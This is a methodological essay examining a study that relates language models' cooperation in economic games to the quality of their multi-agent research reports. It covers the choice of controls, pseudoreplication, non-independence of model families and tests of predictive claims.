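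Instruction-following probably plays several of these roles at once. In one plausible diagram, later training raises both cooperation and instruction-following, ability raises both instruction-following and report quality, and instruction-following itself improves the reports. Cinelli and colleagues describe such a case as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". If the true effect of cooperation is 0.10 and every other effect in the diagram is 0.5, the estimate is 0.23 without controlling for instruction-following and 0.03 with the control. The true effect lies between the two estimates, which is a reason to publish both. It may fall outside them if ability also affects cooperation directly and the general benchmarks fail to capture this.

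### Does instruction-following come before other abilities?

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the order of abilities from benchmark scores. They used 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results on six benchmarks, including IFEval, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and a set of hard mathematics problems. Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and they identified the base for 3,360 of them.

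They treat the base model as a confounder because fine-tuned versions of a stronger base do better on every benchmark. They therefore analyse the models built on each base as a separate group and look for a structure that the groups share. In their main result, from four bases (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), general ability affects instruction-following, and both can affect mathematics. The estimated link from instruction-following to mathematics is about twice as strong in the Qwen groups (0.54 and 0.59) as in the Llama groups (0.27 and 0.31).

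Correlations alone can't reveal an order like this, so the result depends on further assumptions. Jin and colleagues assume that

- each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few latent capabilities, with the same weights for every base;
- the capabilities affect one another along straight lines and without loops, in the same order for every base, though the strengths may differ;
- within each group, every capability has its own source of variation, which is nearly independent of the others and doesn't follow a bell curve.

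Independent component analysis, a statistical method, can then separate the sources, and a search over possible orders finds the one that fits all the groups best. The assumption that the sources are independent is strong. If skilful developers improve both instruction-following and mathematics when they fine-tune a model, the two will rise together within a group even if neither affects the other.

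Jin and colleagues checked how sensitive the order is by adding two smaller base models. The factor they had interpreted as general ability changed into a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, but the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. The factor they call instruction-following also partly reflects mathematics, because the mathematics score has almost as much weight in it as IFEval. When applied to three mathematics subjects from MMLU, the method placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive.

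They also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and retested them.

| Base model | IFEval | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 41 → 40 |

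Mathematics improved only in the two Qwen models. Given the estimated link of 0.27, Llama-3-8B's 38-point rise on IFEval should have raised its mathematics score by roughly 10 points, but the score didn't change. Jin and colleagues also point out that, for all four base models, the instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard do better at mathematics on average than the base, excluding those specialised in mathematics. But the training of these versions may have differed from the base in other ways, so the gains can't be attributed to instruction-following alone.

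The experiment is more informative about what IFEval measures. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points while MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most one, so IFEval can't be only a proxy for general ability. Some of the rise must come from practice on the test itself, since the models were trained on its prompts. Still, a developer can evidently change a model's IFEval score a great deal without making the model more knowledgeable. Because the score depends so much on later training, controlling for it could also absorb that training's effect on cooperation.

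None of the six benchmarks measures cooperation, so the order that Jin and colleagues infer doesn't show whether instruction-following comes before or after a cooperative disposition. It does suggest a possible problem with MATH-500. If following instructions helps models give mathematical answers in the right form, a study that drops IFEval but keeps MATH-500 still partly controls for instruction-following.

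### Reading the coefficients of the controls

A regression gives each control its own coefficient, which can easily be mistaken for another finding. In the cooperation study, each outcome runs from 0 to 1, and each coefficient below is the expected difference in the outcome for a one-standard-deviation increase in the control.

| Control | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +0.005 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
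| MMLU-Pro | +0.014 | −0.094 | −0.154 |
| MATH-500 | +0.001 | +0.020 | +0.109 |
| Model size (logarithm) | +0.004 | +0.045 | +0.081 |

The MMLU-Pro coefficient for accuracy is negative in the paper's text but +0.014 in its table. The credible intervals exclude zero for every figure except the effects of MATH-500 and size on accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues put the negative signs for MMLU-Pro down to suppression, in which a predictor's coefficient grows or changes sign because it correlates with other predictors in the same regression. Suppose, for illustration, that IFEval correlates 0.6 with report quality and MMLU-Pro correlates 0.2. Since the two benchmarks correlate 0.56, a model one standard deviation above average on MMLU-Pro is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above average on IFEval. That alone would suggest a quality score 0.56 × 0.6, or 0.34, standard deviations above average.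 The actual figure is only 0.2, so the regression gives MMLU-Pro a negative coefficient to make up the difference:

(0.2 − 0.56 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.56²) = −0.20

IFEval's coefficient rises at the same time, from 0.6 to 0.71. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores still write better reports on average, and do worse only when compared with models that have the same IFEval score.

Even without suppression, a control's coefficient is usually not its total effect. Knowledge might improve reports by helping models to share resources sensibly, understand instructions and calculate correctly. The regression holds the game scores, IFEval and MATH-500 constant, so the coefficient on knowledge leaves out the benefits that come through them. One regression can rarely estimate the effects of both cooperation and ability, because ability is a confounder for the first effect and cooperation is a possible mediator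 of the second. In the common-cause row of the arrow table, instruction-following has a coefficient of 0.60 but a total effect of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70.

The positive coefficients for IFEval need the same caution. Kumar and colleagues take them to confirm that instruction-following "contributes to multi-agent task success independently of cooperative dispositions". That may well be true, given how many rules the teams have to follow, but the regression does not control for how much work a developer puts into later training, which might raise both IFEval scores and report quality.

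The six game scores are also controls for one another. In the common-pool game, models that take one standard deviation more have reports 0.651 higher in quality, a very large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version where players can pay to punish group members who take too much, the coefficient is −0.520. Both scores measure how much a model takes from a common pool, so they probably correlate highly, and few models will be high on one and low on the other. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games, the predicted difference in quality is only 0.651 − 0.520, or 0.131.

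Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity to punishment. This is consistent with the algebra, since the two coefficients together favour models that take less when others can punish them. But the size of the contrast is uncertain. Their main analysis estimates the models' dispositions from the games and the reports together. When they estimate the dispositions from the games alone before fitting the reports, the coefficients shrink to 0.418 and −0.261, although their sum hardly changes, at 0.157.

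### Choosing the controls

Researchers can't tell from the scores which role instruction-following plays, so they should draw the causal diagram and state what they believe about each arrow before they look at the results. Otherwise they could call IFEval a confounder if the estimate holds up after they control for it, and a mediator if it doesn't.

Some of the arrows are easy to check. If weak instruction-following distorts the game scores through badly formatted answers, some models should often give answers that the software can't read. A study can report how often each model does this. If almost every answer is valid, formatting can't matter much, although instruction-following could still affect which numbers a model chooses.

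The researchers can then report the trait's coefficient with no benchmark scores as controls, with general scores only, and with instruction-following added. Kumar and colleagues' main results include all their controls at once, so readers can't see how adding IFEval changed the coefficients. MMLU-Pro is a better general score to use than MATH-500, because MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed when Jin and colleagues trained models to follow instructions. Controls for the conditions of the task, such as the budget, should be the same in all three versions.

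Suppose the estimate is 0.40 with no controls, 0.25 after controlling for general ability, and 0.22 after also controlling for instruction-following. The role of instruction-following then makes little practical difference, and researchers can turn to how well the general scores measure ability. If the last estimate is 0.05 instead, most of what remained after controlling for general ability depends on which causal diagram is correct. Researchers who regard instruction-following as a common cause should prefer 0.05, while those who regard it as a mediator should prefer 0.25 as the estimate of cooperation's total effect. Those who think it is both should report the two figures as a range and explain which arrows would have to be missing from the diagram for either to be right.

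## How much can a few dozen related models show?

After choosing their controls, researchers still have to work out how precise their result is. Kumar and colleagues report very narrow credible intervals. For example, models that give one standard deviation more in the Collective Risk game write reports that are 0.002 more accurate on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.003. Of the 18 coefficients linking the six games to the three outcomes, 17 have intervals that exclude zero.

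This precision comes from the 3,473 rows in the regression. Each row is one model under one condition, a combination of task, budget and other settings. But the study has only 41 models, and each model's six game scores do not change from row to row.

### Why more runs don't replace more models

A researcher could interview a million people in 41 countries to learn whether warm climates make people happier, but she would still be comparing only 41 climates. Similarly, extra runs of one model measure the quality of its reports more precisely, but they don't show whether other models that play the games in the same way also write good reports.

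Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two models differ on ten test questions, and the first gets six right while the second gets the other four. This is very weak evidence that the first model is better, with a p-value of 0.75. If both models always repeat their answers and researchers run the test 100 times, the score becomes 600 to 400. Treating the reruns as independent then gives a p-value below one in a billion, although they add no new information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that such reruns can make a p-value arbitrarily small. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about psychologists who treat many responses from one model as if they came from many people.

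The survey statistician Leslie Kish found a formula for the size of the problem, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite in their discussion of how to analyse tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of rows per model, which is about 85 with 3,473 rows and 41 models. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the unexplained variance that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

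| ICC | Design effect | Effective observations | How many times wider the intervals should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,473 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 670 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 371 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 26.1 | 133 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.9 | 81 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 84.7 | 41 | 9.2 |

At an ICC of 0.3, doubling the number of models would raise the effective sample size from 133 to 266, while doubling the number of conditions for each model would raise it only to 135.

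The formula assumes that every model has the same number of rows, but in this study the number ranges from 6 to 179. Adjusting for this reduces the 133 effective observations to about 100. The six models with the highest MMLU-Pro scores have 99 conditions between them, while the six Granite models have 857, so the regression gives the strongest models very little weight. (The paper's counts for each model add up to 3,560, slightly more than the 3,473 in the regression.)

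For a regression coefficient, the analyst has to multiply the ICC by a second ICC, which measures how constant the predictor is within each model. Game scores never change within a model, so their second ICC is 1 and the penalty applies in full. Team size varies within models, so its second ICC is close to 0 and the extra runs do add information.

Kumar and colleagues' other regression, which predicts how cooperatively models play the games, shows the difference. It has 89,475 observations and gives each model its own intercept, so that a model can be more or less cooperative for reasons the regression doesn't include. The interval for the effect of a prompt asking models to consider what other players are thinking is only 0.010 wide, because the same models played with and without the prompt. The interval for being a thinking variant is 0.177 wide, because that never changes within any of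 the 41 entries.

### Two versions, opposite signs

Kumar and colleagues posted their paper in April 2026 and revised it in October. In the first version, the interval for the effect of thinking on game play ran from 0.024 to 0.034, which looked like firm evidence of an effect. In the revision, it runs from −0.067 to 0.110. They had added an intercept for each model, which would be expected to widen the interval in this way, but they also made other changes.

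The regression that predicts the reports has no such intercept, at least in the formula the paper prints:

outcome = α + β·(game dispositions) + γ·(conditions) + δ·(benchmarks, size and thinking) + error

If a model writes good reports for a reason that isn't in this formula, that reason affects all of its rows, but the formula treats them as dozens of independent successes. The intervals for the game scores are therefore too narrow, unless the code contains a term missing from the printed formula. If reasons outside the formula made the models' accuracy vary with a standard deviation of just 0.02, the standard error for a standardised game score would be at least 0.02/√41, or 0.003, and its interval at least ±0.006. The published interval for Collective Risk is ±0.001.

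The missing intercept may also affect the game scores. The main analysis estimates each model's dispositions from its games and its reports together, so it can adjust a disposition slightly to fit the reports better. When Kumar and colleagues estimate the dispositions from the games alone, the share of the variation in quality that the regression explains falls from 53% to 41%. A drop of that size suggests that the dispositions had absorbed some differences between models that didn't show up in the games, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that little information leaks from the reports into the dispositions. An intercept for each model could account for those differences instead.

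The results for completeness also changed between versions. In both versions, the intervals for the first two rows below exclude zero.

| Game score | First version | Latest version (95% interval) | Latest version, dispositions from games alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.150 | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) | −0.022 (−0.067 to 0.021) |
| Common pool with punishment: tokens taken | −0.578 | +0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) | +0.119 (0.031 to 0.204) |
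| O-Ring: tokens taken | Negative | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) | −0.214 (−0.236 to −0.192) |

A reader in April would have concluded that models which make more effort in Weakest-Link write more complete reports, but by October would have concluded the opposite. The coefficient moved by 0.246, about five times the new estimate's margin of error. A credible interval doesn't account for how much the estimate might change under another reasonable analysis.

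The new intercepts can't explain these reversals, because they belong to the regression on game play, but several other things seem to have changed. The control scores for the four Gemma 4 models now come from a technical report published in July. One passage of the revised paper lists only IFEval as a control, although the regression has five controls for the models. Another describes quality as a heuristic score, although an AI judge now rates the reports. If these passages are left over from the first version, the controls and the scoring changed too. Any difference in the models, the sampled conditions or the form of the regression could also have changed the coefficients. Finding the cause would require rerunning the first analysis with one change at a time.

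The O-Ring result held up better, because taking more tokens in that game is associated with less complete reports in both versions. This makes it the most credible game result, although unmeasured ability could still explain it.

### Eleven predictors for 41 models

The regression uses eleven predictors, six game scores and five controls. With one average outcome for each of 41 models, eleven columns of random numbers would explain 11/40, or 27.5%, of the variance on average. A game score's partial correlation with the outcome would have to be at least 0.36 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.03 if all 3,473 rows were independent.

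Correlated predictors make the problem worse, because a regression can separate the effects of two predictors only from cases in which they differ. If two predictors correlate at r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 5.0 when r is 0.98.

The two common-pool scores, with coefficients on quality of +0.651 (without punishment) and −0.520 (with punishment), are probably such a pair. The interval for the first coefficient is 0.108 wide, compared with 0.015 for IFEval. The paper's figures imply that quality has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across all rows. If the two scores correlated at 0.9, these coefficients alone would produce predictions with a standard deviation of 0.29, nearly twice as large. Either the other predictors cancel much of this variation, or the correlation between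 the two scores is closer to 0.98.

When two predictors are this highly correlated, the data determine the sum of their coefficients much more precisely than the difference. At a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference is ten times that of the sum. This fits the check that estimated dispositions from games alone, where the sum hardly changed but the difference fell from 1.171 to 0.679.

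Kumar and colleagues' claim about sensitivity to punishment depends on that difference, so it may rest on a handful of models that play the two games differently. Those models could also be responding to something other than punishment, such as group size, which was always five in the game with punishment but three, five, eight or ten in the ordinary game. A plot of one score against the other would show which models scored differently in the two games, and researchers could then check how those models behaved.

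### Related models

Even 41 overstates the number of independent models. Five entries have the same weights as another entry and differ only in whether the model generates reasoning before its answer, so there are at most 36 different sets of weights. Fifteen entries are Qwen models from Alibaba and eight are Gemma models from Google. The paper sorts the models into 12 families, two of which contain only one model. If a researcher ran the regression on the 12 family averages, eleven predictors and an intercept would fit them perfectly, even if every score were random.

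Several studies find that related models behave alike. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) applied biologists' methods for drawing family trees to the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models, and recovered many of the known relationships. The distance between models also helped predict their benchmark scores. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matched each of 163 models to the model whose single-token answers were most similar to its own. The match came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

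Models in the same family can be very similar. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes 20 variants of one model, built under known training settings. Every pair of variants had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.94 in which questions they got right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The paper calculates that the 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters. That figure doesn't apply to a study of traits, because models also agree when a question is easy or hard. The gap between 0.67 and 0.53 is better evidence that family matters.

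Kish's formula can roughly estimate how much information is lost because models in the same family resemble each other. The average model in the cooperation study belongs to a family of about five. If half of the variance in a trait lies between families, as does half of the unexplained variance in report quality, the design effect is about 1 + 4.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2. The 41 models then provide about as much information as 20 unrelated ones.

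Smaller studies are common. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen tested 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models saw real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and predicted the same people's answers to six others. The questionnaires correlated more strongly in the models' predictions than in the people's real answers. This exaggeration tended to be greater in models whose internal activity reflected the relationships between the questionnaires more clearly, with a correlation of 0.68, or 0.69 after controlling for model size.

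To calculate the interval for a partial correlation r from n models with k controls, researchers usually convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − k − 3)

For r = 0.69, z is 0.848 and the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.316. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.23 to 1.47, which corresponds to correlations from 0.22 to 0.90. The true relationship could therefore be weak or very strong. If the 14 models provided only as much information as seven independent ones, the interval for the correlation would run from −0.28 to 0.96.

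Hsu and colleagues also found the internal structure in large instruction-tuned models but not in base models. Their correlation may therefore largely reflect the difference between these two groups, and any other effect of instruction tuning could explain it. Controlling for size doesn't rule that out.

### Which models get into a study

The models in the cooperation study had to support tool calling, because the science teams run code and save files through tools. Selecting models this way can distort the relationship between cooperation and ability, just as controlling for a collider can. Suppose the two are unrelated among all open models, and a model supports tool calling only if the sum of its standardised scores on both is above average. Among the models that qualify, cooperation and ability then correlate at −0.47, because a less able model can qualify only if it is very cooperative.

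In practice, tool support depends on many other things, such as release date, so the distortion is probably much smaller. In this example, the distortion would also make cooperation look less useful than it is, because the more cooperative models would tend to be less able, so it couldn't explain a positive association between cooperation and good reports.

Kumar and colleagues also left out closed frontier models, partly so that the AI judges would never rate their own reports and partly so that others could repeat the experiments cheaply. Both reasons are sensible, but the results cover only open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

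The number of conditions varies between models, which could be another source of selection. Gemma 4 31B may have only 6 conditions because it used about 454,000 tokens per run. But Nemotron 3 Nano 30B has only 8, and heavy token use can't be the reason, since it used about 36,000 per run, fewer than almost any other model. If some conditions are missing because the teams failed, the remaining reports make those models look better than they are.

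### How to analyse so few models

The simplest improvement is to give the outcome regression an intercept for each model and each family, as Kumar and colleagues did for game play. These must be random intercepts, modelled as draws from a bell curve whose spread is estimated from the data. If each model's intercept could take any value, the intercepts would explain every difference between models and leave nothing for the game scores to explain.

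Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether the position of a language's affixes (prefixes or suffixes) correlates with whether its adpositions, words such as "in", come before or after the noun. French and Spanish are not independent evidence, because both inherited much of their grammar from Latin. Giving each language family its own component greatly improved the statistical model. The log Bayes factor was about 170, and 5 usually counts as very strong evidence.

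With only 12 families of AI models, it is hard to estimate how much families differ. In the regression on game play, the standard deviation between families is 0.084, but its interval runs from 0.030 to 0.163. Adjusting the standard errors for clustering instead also becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 clusters, and write that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12%.

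Researchers can also resample whole families. They draw 12 families at random from the 12 in the study, allowing repeats, then refit the regression and record the coefficient. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the coefficients shows how much the result depends on which families were included. The ten Qwen3 entries would be missing from about 35% of the draws. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled whole groups of conversations, each group from one pair of models. The intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as when it treated the conversations as independent. That comparison had only five groups, so even the wider intervals may have been too narrow.

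*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) resampled its 16 families of datasets 10,000 times. It had only six families of algorithms, too few for resampling to work well, so it refitted the regression leaving out one algorithm family at a time. Doing the same for the cooperation study would take only 12 more regressions. If a coefficient changed sign without the Qwen3 models, it would be evidence about Qwen3 more than about cooperation in general. Related families may share data and methods, so it would also be worth leaving out one developer at a time. One of those regressions would exclude all 15 Qwen models.

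Using fewer predictors would also help. A researcher could combine the games into one cooperation score and the benchmarks into one ability score, and keep size as a third predictor. Three random predictors would explain 7.5% of the differences between 41 models on average, compared with 27.5% for eleven. But a combined cooperation score would hide which kind of cooperation matters, including any real difference between O-Ring and Weakest-Link. If that difference is the main question, the researcher should choose one or two games before looking at the reports. Otherwise she can pick from 18 coefficients afterwards, and some will look convincing by chance.

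## What does a purely predictive claim allow?

Even if ability explains the whole link between cooperation and good reports, a buyer may still find the games useful, because she only needs them to pick out models that will work well in teams. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, calls this predictive modelling, which means using a statistical model to predict new observations. In explanatory modelling, researchers use a statistical model to test a causal theory. Both often use the same kind of regression, so readers can't tell from a table of coefficients which one the researcher had in mind.

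A variable needs no causal role to be a good predictor. Missing entries in a company's accounts can help predict fraud, even though filling them in wouldn't stop it. But the variable's value has to be available when someone makes the forecast. In Shmueli's example, the barrel helps explain why a wine turned out well, but it can't help predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

A confounded trait can be a good screening test in the same way. If ability correlated 0.9 with both cooperation and report quality, and cooperation had no effect on quality, a buyer who picked the more cooperative of two random models would still get the one that writes better reports about 80% of the time.

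Residual confounding helps with prediction, even though it misleads anyone looking for a cause. In the earlier example, ability correlated 0.7 with both the trait and the outcome, and controlling for a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 left a false partial correlation of 0.16 between them. That benchmark alone predicts 39.2% of the variance in the outcome, and adding the trait raises this to 40.8%. The trait improves the prediction because its score is a second measure of ability and corrects some of the noise in the benchmark. If the benchmark's reliability were 0.5, adding the trait would raise the variance predicted from 24.5% to 32.5%.

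More predictors don't always make a better forecast, though. Shmueli splits the expected error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Prediction error has three parts. The first is noise that no model can predict. The second is bias, which comes from using the wrong statistical model, for example by leaving out a real cause. The third comes from estimating coefficients from limited data. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to keep bias low, while a forecaster wants the lowest total error and may leave out a real cause to get it.

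With 41 AI models and one average outcome for each, this trade-off matters. In an ordinary regression with bell-shaped predictors, estimating the coefficients multiplies the squared error for a new case by about

(n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − p − 2))

where n is the number of models and p the number of predictors. The factor is 1.18 for the five controls in the cooperation study and 1.43 for the controls plus the six game scores. The games therefore improve the forecast only if they explain more than about 18% of the variance that the controls leave. If they explained 10%, adding them would make the forecast worse, even though they carried real information.

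### "Association" as a hedge

Researchers can also use predictive language to suggest a causal claim they don't defend. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, had reviewers rate the wording of 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the sentences that linked exposure to outcome. The most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate", and more than half of the reviewers thought "association" had some causal meaning.

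Journals encourage this vocabulary. JAMA, for example, allows causal language only for randomised trials, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of medical studies of "risk factors". Some of the reviewed studies nevertheless discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, tested how such wording affects expert readers. They showed 142 people, mostly psychologists, summaries of two hypothetical studies, one in causal language and one in statistical language such as "predicts". Participants rated a study's design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the summary used statistical language. They were also at least as willing to accept policy recommendations that depended on a causal effect.

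The sample was small and many participants misread the materials. Only 55 of the 142 met all the criteria set in advance. When asked how many of the summaries used explicitly causal language, 53 said that both did. These answers weaken the experiment, but they also suggest that many experts read "predicts" as a causal word.

Some researchers make a causal claim, then retreat to claiming only an association when challenged. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues compare this to a motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders leave a pleasant courtyard for a fortified mound when attacked. They exempt work that aims only to predict.

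Kumar and colleagues partly qualify for this exemption, since screening models is a predictive use. But they describe their coefficients as capturing "the effect of latent game dispositions" on the reports. They also suggest training models to cooperate, which would improve the reports only if there is such an effect. A reader can test any recommendation by asking whether it would still make sense if the trait had no effect.

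### Forecasting for an unseen family

A predictive claim needs evidence from cases that were not used to fit the regression, because a regression also fits chance patterns in its data. Researchers often skip this step. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. It found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, but only seven of them built or tested predictions properly.

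The cases to hold out depend on who will use the forecast. Someone predicting the next run of a model already in the study can hold out runs, and more runs of that model will help. A buyer considering a new developer's model needs a test that holds out whole model families. She also needs to know whether the new measure improves on information she can easily get, such as model size and published benchmark scores.

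Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran this kind of test in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They studied abilities instead of behavioural traits, but the same design would work for cooperation. They asked whether four common-sense benchmarks and a revised version of each could predict results on eight other language tasks. The four benchmarks cover ambiguous references (WinoGrande), everyday events (HellaSwag), social situations (Social IQA) and physical objects (Physical IQA). The 23 models came from six families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Three other benchmarks, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic, served as general controls.

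They first calculated partial rank correlations between the common-sense benchmarks and the tasks, controlling for model size, family and the general benchmarks. None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the common-sense benchmarks add nothing, because with only 23 models and nine controls (size, five indicators for the six families and three general benchmarks), a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.53 to be significant even before the correction.

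For the forecasting test, they fitted a regression to five families and used it to predict every model in the sixth, then repeated this until each family had been the one left out. One version used only size and the average control score, and the others added average common-sense scores. They used ridge regression, which deliberately shrinks the coefficients, accepting some bias in return for less estimation error. They then pooled the 23 predictions and calculated

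R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression did no better than guessing the average every time. On new cases R² can be negative, which means the regression did worse than that guess. The table gives results for accuracy and for macro-F1, a score that gives each answer category equal weight. For the first two tasks, the figures without common-sense scores follow from the gains that Gevers and Daelemans report.

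| Task | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs (what a character wrongly believes) | 0.483, up from −0.283 | 0.271, up from −0.424 |
| TRIP (physical changes in a story) | 0.451, up from 0.040 | 0.397, up from 0.007 |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | 0.242 | 0.077 |
| TimeDial (time in dialogues) | Positive | Not used |
| Implicature; Indirect Requests | Not positive | Positive |
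| CEI (emotions and intentions); SARC7 (sarcasm) | Negative | Negative |

Much of the 0.766 gain for accuracy on False Beliefs comes from a poor baseline. Size and control scores predicted worse than guessing the average would, so the improvement over guessing the average is 0.483. The figures in the first two rows are also somewhat optimistic, because they are for the best of several versions with common-sense scores. Nine of the 23 models are base models from 2022 and 2023, and the other 14 are instruction-tuned models from 2024, so a benchmark might predict well partly by separating these two groups. The failures are uncertain too, because CEI has only 31 questions. A score of 50% therefore has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so part of what the regression failed to predict was noise.

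The two analyses don't contradict each other. Controlling for family removes the average differences between families, which a forecast for a new family has to predict. Common-sense scores could therefore help a buyer even if they didn't predict which model within a family is better.

The benchmarks were still poor guides to the best model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were shuffled at random. The benchmarks predicted the top three somewhat better. Gevers and Daelemans divided the number of models in both top threes by the number in either, so two top threes that share one model score 0.2. The average score was at most 0.25 for any benchmark, compared with about 0.08 by chance.

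The revised benchmarks, which fix known flaws in the originals, did not predict better overall. The ranking of models on WinoGrande correlated 0.883 with their ranking on False Beliefs, but the ranking on WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, correlated only 0.351. Fixing a benchmark may improve it as a measure of common sense and still make it a worse predictor of a particular task.

### Can the cooperation games forecast?

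Kumar and colleagues fit their regression to all 41 models and don't test it on any others. Their main analysis has a further problem as a forecast because its joint fit uses the reports to help estimate the game dispositions.

How much the reports can shift a disposition depends on how precisely each source measures it. With the coefficients and the other dispositions held fixed, the weights are

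weight of the games = 1/SE²

weight of the reports = mβ²/τ²

Here SE is the standard error of the game score, m is the number of report rows for the model, β is the game's coefficient and τ is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the reports. For the common-pool game and report quality, β is 0.651, τ is 0.11 and the average model has about 85 rows, which gives the reports a weight of about 3,000. A game score with a standard error of 0.1 has a weight of 100, so the reports would supply 97% of the information about how that model plays the game.

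Suppose this model's reports are 0.05 better than the regression predicts. Raising its common-pool disposition by 0.07 standard deviations, less than one standard error, closes almost the whole gap. The regression then appears to have predicted the reports from the game. Kumar and colleagues consider the risk low because the game scores are precise compared with the differences between models. The scores' precision relative to the reports also matters. With these figures, the games would outweigh the reports only if the game scores' standard error were below about 0.018. The reported standard errors range from 0.0001 to 0.253.

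In their two-stage fit, Kumar and colleagues instead draw 25 sets of plausible dispositions from the games alone, then use these sets to predict the reports.

| Outcome | R², joint fit | R², two-stage fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.296 |
| Quality | 0.533 | 0.405 |
| Completeness | 0.293 | 0.248 |

The reports seem to have had little influence on the dispositions for accuracy, but nearly a quarter of the apparent fit for quality disappears in the two-stage figures. These figures are also the relevant ones for a buyer, who has no reports from a new model when she decides whether to try it. A disposition estimated partly from the reports, like the barrel in Shmueli's wine example, isn't available when the prediction is needed.

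The 0.405 is still a measure of fit within the sample, since Kumar and colleagues estimated the coefficients and tested them on the same 41 models. It also includes the contributions of benchmark scores, size, task type and the other conditions. They don't report R² for the same regression without the games, so readers can't tell how much the games add.

The large coefficients could lead to poor predictions for unfamiliar models. Shmueli notes that strongly correlated predictors are less of a problem for prediction than for explanation, and the opposite coefficients of the two common-pool games mostly cancel out if a new model plays both games alike. But if a model takes one standard deviation more than average in the ordinary game and is average in everything else, the joint fit predicts a quality of about 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25 for its reports on anomaly detection, one of the four science tasks,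 although the scale ends at 1.

A fair test would be to leave out each of the 12 families in turn, estimate the dispositions of its models from the games alone, and use those estimates to predict the models' average report scores. The baseline would be the same prediction made from only model size and benchmark scores. Kumar and colleagues have all the data for this.

### Is a game cheaper than a trial run?

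Kumar and colleagues report in their introduction that using the games takes a median of 67 times less time and 38 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). The times in the body of the paper show a smaller advantage. One round of simulations covering all six games takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science teams. A reliable profile needs about 20 rounds, or 30 minutes, which is about as long as three science-team runs.

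A buyer could instead spend those 30 minutes on three science runs and look at the reports directly. The average of three runs would be noisy, but it would measure what she cares about. The case for screening is incomplete until we know whether a model's games or its first three runs better predict the rest of its reports. Kumar and colleagues could test this with their data.

The games save more time if a buyer would otherwise run a long trial. They take about a tenth as long as running the teams 30 times for each model. They would also save time if one profile could predict success in many workflows, since each workflow needs its own trial runs. But all four science tasks use the same sequence of teams and the same kind of report, so the study provides little evidence about other workflows. Trials of this workflow are also cheap. At the study's simulated token prices, a run with the median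 number of input and output tokens costs about 15 cents.

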